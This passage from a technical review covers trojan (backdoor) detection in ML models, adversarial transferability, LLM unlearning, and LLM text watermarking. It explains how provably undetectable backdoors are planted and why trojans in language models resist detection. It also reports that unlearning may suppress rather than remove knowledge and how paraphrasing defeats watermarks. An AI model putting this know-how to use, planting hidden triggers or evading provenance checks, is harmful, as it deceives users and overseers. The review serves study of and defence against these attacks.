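In April 2022, a few months before the competition, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some trojans are impossible to detect in practice. They call a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm, including one not yet invented, can distinguish the trojaned model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

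With black-box access, the result applies to any classifier. The trojan responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that is easy to check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a defender cannot find an input on which the trojaned model and the original differ unless they break the signature scheme, so no choice of queries would help MNTD. The construction's weakness is that the network must contain the machinery for checking signatures. An engineer examining the model's architecture would notice it, as TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out.

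Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed trojans that stay hidden from a defender with white-box access and the training data. Their proof covers only two simple types of model, both of which pass the input through a layer of random numbers and learn a rule from the results. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. To notice the tampering, a defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For one type of model, the problem is related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the other it is related to finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in a random network. These beliefs are unproven, and the guarantee would fail if someone found a fast method.

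The theorem is compatible with the competition results because its white-box proof does not extend to the networks the winners examined, which were deep networks whose layers were all trained. The winners' success in reading those networks' parameters also shows only that particular trojans left traces, and does not rule out better-hidden ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that planting a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters "may be challenging".

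Goldwasser and colleagues argue that anyone using a model from an untrusted source must assume it could have a trojan, and they look for ways to make trojans harmless without finding them. The trainer could prove that it had followed an agreed procedure with properly random numbers. This would suit a customer who only rents computing power, but it is harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise and chooses the procedure. A user could also add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, but choosing the right amount would require knowing how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knew the amount could design a trigger to survive it. Slightly retraining the model is not a safe alternative, because the signature-based trojans can persist through it.

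### TrojAI and trigger inversion

TrojAI tested detectors on a much wider range of models than the challenge did. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) launched TrojAI in 2019, and the standards agency NIST ran its public leaderboard. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), identifies two main ways of finding trojans in finished models: weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the parameters, and trigger inversion. Query-based meta-classifiers such as MNTD are not one of the two main ways.

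Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of other models. Reese and colleagues found that it becomes much less effective on large, complex models, where the trojan's effect on the parameters is too slight to stand out. They describe trigger inversion as slower but arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked in one field, such as image recognition, often needed substantial changes to work in another.

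Trigger inversion has a persistent problem with false alarms. Clean models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a search for a small pattern that changes a model's answer may succeed even when there is no trojan. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by searching with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the classifier under inspection steers the picture towards one class and away from another. The generator tends to produce structured patterns, which are more likely to resemble a real trigger than the noise-like patterns of earlier searches. DISTIL then adds the pattern to other images and treats the model as suspect if their labels change too.

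On TrojAI's round 11, DISTIL classified 80.4% of models correctly, compared with 61.7% for the next-best trigger-inversion method and 52.9% for Neural Cleanse. In the same round, the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues had an AUC of 99%. Accuracy and AUC are not directly comparable, but the gap is probably due to the linear classifier's use of labelled examples from the same source, which DISTIL does not need. The older K-Arm method did better than DISTIL in three of the six rounds of image classifiers. On object detectors, DISTIL's accuracy was only 63.7%, compared with 54.3% for the best alternative.

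The winner can therefore change from one set of models to the next. NIST warns on the leaderboard that a score measures performance on one dataset, not a detector's general quality.

### Language models

Some of these methods work on small language models. Huster and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 97% in a TrojAI round on models that answer questions about a text. In an earlier round with three language tasks, it averaged 77%, even after they added more training examples. On the hardest task, it did worse on RoBERTa, the most complex of the three models, than on the simpler ones. Huster and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can learn a trojan without changing its other parameters much. That would also explain why weight analysis worked less well on TrojAI's larger models.

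Reese and colleagues regard trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem. An attacker can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger, so there may be no fixed pattern to search for. There are also far too many possible inputs to test. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models.

MNTD requires training thousands of shadow models, which is feasible for small digit classifiers but would be far beyond almost any defender's budget for large language models. It also needs probabilities for a fixed set of classes, while a language model writes open-ended text.

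A follow-up contest in 2023 set a different task, using a large language model. According to its page on CodaLab, a platform for machine-learning competitions, contestants had to identify trojans that the organisers had planted in the model, and the scoring used trojans outside the training set. Because contestants knew the model contained trojans, the contest did not test whether a detector could tell a trojaned language model from a clean one.

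## Robust ensembles, unlearning and watermarks, 2021 to 2025

Alongside the work on trojans, Xu co-authored papers on attacks on clean models, unwanted answers from language models, and tracing text to the model that generated it. The first of these came out in 2021, the same year as the final version of MNTD.

### Why an attack on one model often fools another

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design or training, a property called transferability. This lets an attacker practise on their own model and then attack one they cannot inspect. Transferability also weakens ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake.

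*TRS* (Yang, Li et al., NeurIPS 2021), with Xu as third author, studied what makes attacks transfer from one model to another. An attacker usually follows the gradient of a model's loss, which gives the change to the pixels that increases the error fastest. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change that harms one model tends to harm the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, and is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

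Perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer. An attack moves the image some distance, and the gradients may have turned by the time it gets there. The models must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. Yang and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small changes to the image, the probability that a targeted attack transfers is at most

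(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary data, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's target label on an unaltered input. The size of the attack is ε, B is the largest size of the gradients, S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and β limits how fast the gradients can change.

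Suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 4, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.5. With identical gradient directions (S = 1), the limit is 0.2/1.5, or about 13%. Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) reduce it to about 11%, and halving B and β as well reduces it to about 7%. In this example, smaller and steadier gradients help more than perpendicular ones. Yang and colleagues also proved a lower limit that rises with gradient similarity, so accurate, smooth models with similar gradients may inevitably share some weaknesses.

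Their training method adds two penalties to the usual classification loss for every pair of models in the ensemble:

λ₁·|cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ₂·max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖)

The first penalty is smallest when the gradients g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. It uses the absolute value of the cosine because the plain cosine is lowest when the gradients are opposite, so minimizing it would train the models to contradict each other. The second penalty reduces the gradients at the point near each training image where they are largest. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

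The table gives the percentage of attacked images that an ensemble still classified correctly. PGD is a strong attack that takes 50 small steps, and FGSM is a weak one that takes a single step. DVERGE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, trains the models on adversarial examples so that they have different weaknesses. Attack size is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

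| Images and attack | Size | DVERGE | Similarity penalty only | Both penalties (TRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PGD | 0.10 | 69.2% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Digits, PGD | 0.15 | 28.8% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.01 | 37.1% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.02 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.02 | 63.8% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.04 | 53.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

Ensembles trained with only the similarity penalty had no resistance to PGD, which supports the theory. Yang and colleagues describe TRS as "slightly less robust" than DVERGE against FGSM, but on CIFAR-10 the gap was 20 to 28 points. They suggest that DVERGE mainly protects the one direction that FGSM uses. The PGD results matter more in practice because an attacker can choose the stronger attack. Other attacks still beat TRS. At its strongest setting, the EAD attack left it with 1.4% accuracy on digits.

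TRS does not guarantee that a stronger attack will fail, but Xu's dissertation includes two Lipschitz-constrained models, which limit how fast the output can change with the input. In *LOT*, Xu, Li and Li (2022) used such a limit to raise the share of CIFAR-10 images with a provably stable correct answer from 59.04% to 63.50%.

### Training a language model to forget

After joining ByteDance, Xu worked mainly on language models. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) describes how to make a model stop giving certain answers using only examples of the answers to avoid, which developers can collect cheaply from user reports. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's preferences between answers and also needs examples of good answers, which people often have to write.

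The method changes the model's parameters θ in small steps:

θ ← θ − ε₁·∇L_forget − ε₂·∇L_random − ε₃·∇L_normal

The three terms do different things, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set their weights:

- **Forgetting:** L_forget is the usual training loss on harmful answers with its sign reversed. Reducing it makes those answers less likely, a technique known as gradient ascent.
- **Random answers:** L_random is the usual loss on unrelated answers to the same harmful prompts, so the model learns to give irrelevant replies.
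- **Normal behaviour:** L_normal measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original model.

Yao and colleagues found that the loss did not reliably show when a model had forgotten. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent alone, the loss on harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still gave such answers. After about 1,000 batches it had stopped, but it also produced nonsense in reply to ordinary questions, which is why the method needs the third term. The ordinary prompts also had to be in the same format as the harmful ones, or the model could learn to respond to the format and ignore the content.

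They tested three uses of unlearning on three models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The uses were stopping harmful answers, stopping a model from reproducing *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* after first training it on the book, and reducing false answers to misleading questions. The table shows how often Llama 2, the largest model, gave the unwanted kind of output on prompts it had not seen during unlearning.

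| Unwanted output | Original model | Without random answers | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Text from the book | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| False answers | 45.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

However, the models often avoided these outputs by producing nothing useful. Most replies to harmful prompts were blank space or nonsense, and most continuations of the book were one repeated character. Yao and colleagues consider this acceptable because the method has no examples of good answers to learn from. Llama 2 also did not learn the correct answers to the misleading questions. Those questions came from a different dataset than the ordinary ones, so the model only had to distinguish the two kinds and stop answering one.

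Yao and colleagues claim better alignment than RLHF with 2% of its computing time. They compared the methods on one model, OPT-1.3B, using 200 harmful prompts from the unlearning data and 200 new ones. After RLHF, 4% of the model's answers to the first set were harmful, and 7.5% of its answers to the second. The full unlearning method reduced these rates to 6% and 7%, so it beat RLHF by only one answer on the new prompts and did worse on the others. Unlearning without the random answers had rates of only 1% and 3%, but mostly because the model produced nonsense.

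A variant that replaced the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it" is better support for the claim. It also left 1% and 3% of answers harmful, its replies were readable, and its score on ordinary questions was close to RLHF's. But the RLHF run used mostly default settings, while Yao and colleagues retuned the weights of the three terms for this variant. The comparison shows that unlearning can stop harmful answers in a small model with little compute, but it is not good evidence that unlearning would beat a well-tuned RLHF run or work as well on a much larger model.

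### Problems with gradient ascent

Later researchers have criticised gradient ascent because it has no natural stopping point. The loss on a word to which the model gives probability p is −log p. Ordinary training pushes this loss towards its minimum of 0. Gradient ascent raises it without limit, from 2.3 at p = 0.1 to 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. The model can therefore keep changing long after the unwanted answer has become very unlikely. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by stopping after 1,000 batches. Their third term also discourages damage, but only on prompts similar to the ordinary ones in the training data.

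Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a review of the field, that gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage a model's general abilities. In experiments in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), two variants of gradient ascent needed a carefully tuned cap on the gradients to stop them growing out of control. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give another reason for the damage in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Much of the text in a typical unlearning dataset is ordinary words unrelated to the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and gradient ascent makes those words less likely too.

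Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a later method, replaces the reversed loss with one that levels off. Let r be the probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability under the original model. In the simplest version, the loss is 2·log(1 + r), which falls from 1.39 at r = 1 to 0.19 at r = 0.1 and 0.02 at r = 0.01. Pushing r down further barely reduces the loss. Ren and colleagues cite a proof by NPO's inventors that it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

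The method of Yao and colleagues has still been useful for comparison. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), for example, uses the version with random answers as a baseline.

### Is the material really gone?

Ren and colleagues distinguish between removing knowledge from a model and suppressing it. Suppressed knowledge remains in the model but does not appear in its output. They report growing evidence that many methods designed to remove knowledge only suppress it. They class gradient ascent as intended for removal, and training on wrong answers or refusals as suppression. Yao and colleagues' method combines the two.

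Yao and colleagues conclude that their models "indeed forget the concept of harmful behaviors", but they tested only what the models wrote. A model that had learned to give blank replies to a certain kind of question would pass the same test even if it kept its knowledge. The false-answer experiment looks especially like suppression rather than forgetting, because the model only had to recognise which questions to avoid. Black-box trojan detectors such as MNTD have a similar weakness, since they also examine only a model's outputs.

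Ren and colleagues note that suppression may be enough to filter harmful answers, but a privacy law that gives people a right to have their data deleted may require real removal. Qiu and colleagues describe a more reliable approach. The developer splits the training data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. To delete something, the developer returns to a copy that was not trained on it and retrains from there. This gives a verifiable guarantee of removal, but a developer cannot apply it to a model that has already finished training.

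### A watermark in the model's parameters

A text watermark is a hidden signal that lets a developer recognise text from their own model. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design, in which the system divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list and makes the green words more likely. A detector then counts the green words in a passage. If half of all words are green, an ordinary passage of 128 words should contain about 64 green ones. A passage with 90 would be 4.6 standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance.

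Paraphrasing weakens this signal because it replaces many of the words. A separate step adds the bias during text generation, so if developers release a model's parameters, anyone running the model can skip that step.

Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, put the watermark in the model's parameters instead. They first train a detector, itself a language model, to tell the original model's text from human text. Then they alternate between training the language model with the detector frozen and training the detector on the language model's latest text with the language model frozen. They train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the detector's score as the reward and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. MNTD's query tuning similarly optimised a detector together with the inputs that make detection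 easier.

The table shows how well the method distinguished the model's text from human answers to 1,000 prompts. KGW is a standard watermark based on word lists. "Detector alone" means Xu and colleagues trained the detector but left the language model unchanged, so the text had no watermark. The last two columns give the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 99% of the model's texts.

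| Model and task | KGW, AUC | Detector alone, AUC | Full method, AUC | Detector alone, false alarms | Full method, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | 96.98% | 98.20% | 99.85% | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, safety questions | 79.30% | 99.04% | 99.97% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, news | 95.09% | 99.63% | 99.89% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, safety questions | 86.13% | 98.64% | 99.47% | 17.0% | 3.8% |

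The detector did well even without a watermark because these models' writing was already easy to distinguish from human writing. The watermark mainly reduced false alarms, which can lead to people being wrongly accused of using AI.

Distinguishing one model's text from another's can be harder. On news, the detector for OPT-1.3B had an AUC of 90.53% against text from Llama 2. Xu and colleagues raised this to 99.94% by adding such text to the training data. But for the Llama 2 detector on safety questions, adding the other model's text lowered the AUC against human writing from 97.83% to 89.29%.

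The watermark did little measurable harm to quality. Watermarked news text was slightly more predictable to a language model than unwatermarked text, which is usually a sign of fluency. Safety scores rose a little for OPT-1.3B and fell a little for Llama 2. These measures could miss changes in style. In the paper's seven sample answers to safety questions for OPT-1.3B, three of the watermarked replies use the word "suitable" and none of the unwatermarked ones do. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that part of the watermark's signal may be a preference for certain stock phrases.

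### Paraphrased and altered text

Xu and colleagues tested the watermark by paraphrasing the text with the Pegasus model. At the strongest setting, the AUC was between 84.90% and 95.85%, compared with 59.66% to 75.34% for KGW. Training the detector on paraphrased text raised the AUC to at least 98.32%. Against DIPPER, a paraphraser that the detector had not trained on, this version's AUC ranged from 86.59% to 100%.

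Random word changes did more damage to the basic version. When Xu and colleagues replaced a fifth of the words in Llama 2's news text, the AUC fell from 99.89% to 54.23%, barely better than guessing. Training on altered text raised the AUC to 100%.

That perfect score may be misleading, because damaging text should not make its watermark easier to find. The improved detector had an AUC of 99.99% on untouched text, and for OPT-1.3B the AUC rose from 99.39% to 100% when half the words were random. Xu and colleagues describe altering only the model's text, so the detector could have learned to recognise the alterations. If so, it might also flag paraphrased or garbled human writing.

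The method also takes more computation than a word-list watermark, because it requires fine-tuning and its detector is a language model rather than a simple count. Xu and colleagues do not know whether a detector would still work after the language model's parameters changed, which matters for models with public parameters because users can retrain them. They also suggest, without testing it, that the watermark may be harder to forge than earlier ones. An and colleagues treat resistance to forgery as a separate goal and use reinforcement learning to design better word lists. They warn that the goals of a good watermark partly conflict, which can make such training unstable.

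### A watermark that carries a message

In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed a way to hide a message in any text, including text written by people. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The method uses two small language models that paraphrase in slightly different ways, the first standing for 0 and the second for 1. To hide the message 101, the second model rewrites the first sentence, the first model the next, and the second model the third. A decoder recovers the message by judging which model wrote each sentence.

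Xu and colleagues again train the paraphrasers and the decoder together. They reward the paraphrasers for each bit that the decoder reads correctly and for staying close to the original meaning. Before this, they train the two paraphrasers to write differently from each other, because the decoder needs some difference to learn from.

A passage of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) carried 5.57 bits on average, and the decoder read 95.63% of the bits correctly. If errors are independent, it would read the whole message correctly about 78% of the time. The AUC for telling watermarked from ordinary text was 99.81%, compared with 93.92% for the best competing method. The AUC rose above 99.99% when the system paraphrased each text five times and kept the version easiest to detect.

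The watermark made a small but detectable difference to the text. After seeing ten sentences from each paraphraser, a GPT model identified the source of new sentences with 57.0% accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this close to guessing, but over 2,000 sentences it is about six standard errors above 50%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Paraphrasing remained the main weakness. The AUC fell to 93.10% when another model translated the text into Spanish and back, and to about 86% when it paraphrased the text directly. Training on altered text raised these scores to between 92.39% and 97.09%. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught fewer directly paraphrased texts after this training. The share fell from 43.9% to 36.8% with one paraphraser and from 53.7% to 45.7% with the other. Xu and colleagues point out that no amount of training can remove this weakness entirely, because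 a paraphraser could happen to restore the original text exactly, without the watermark.
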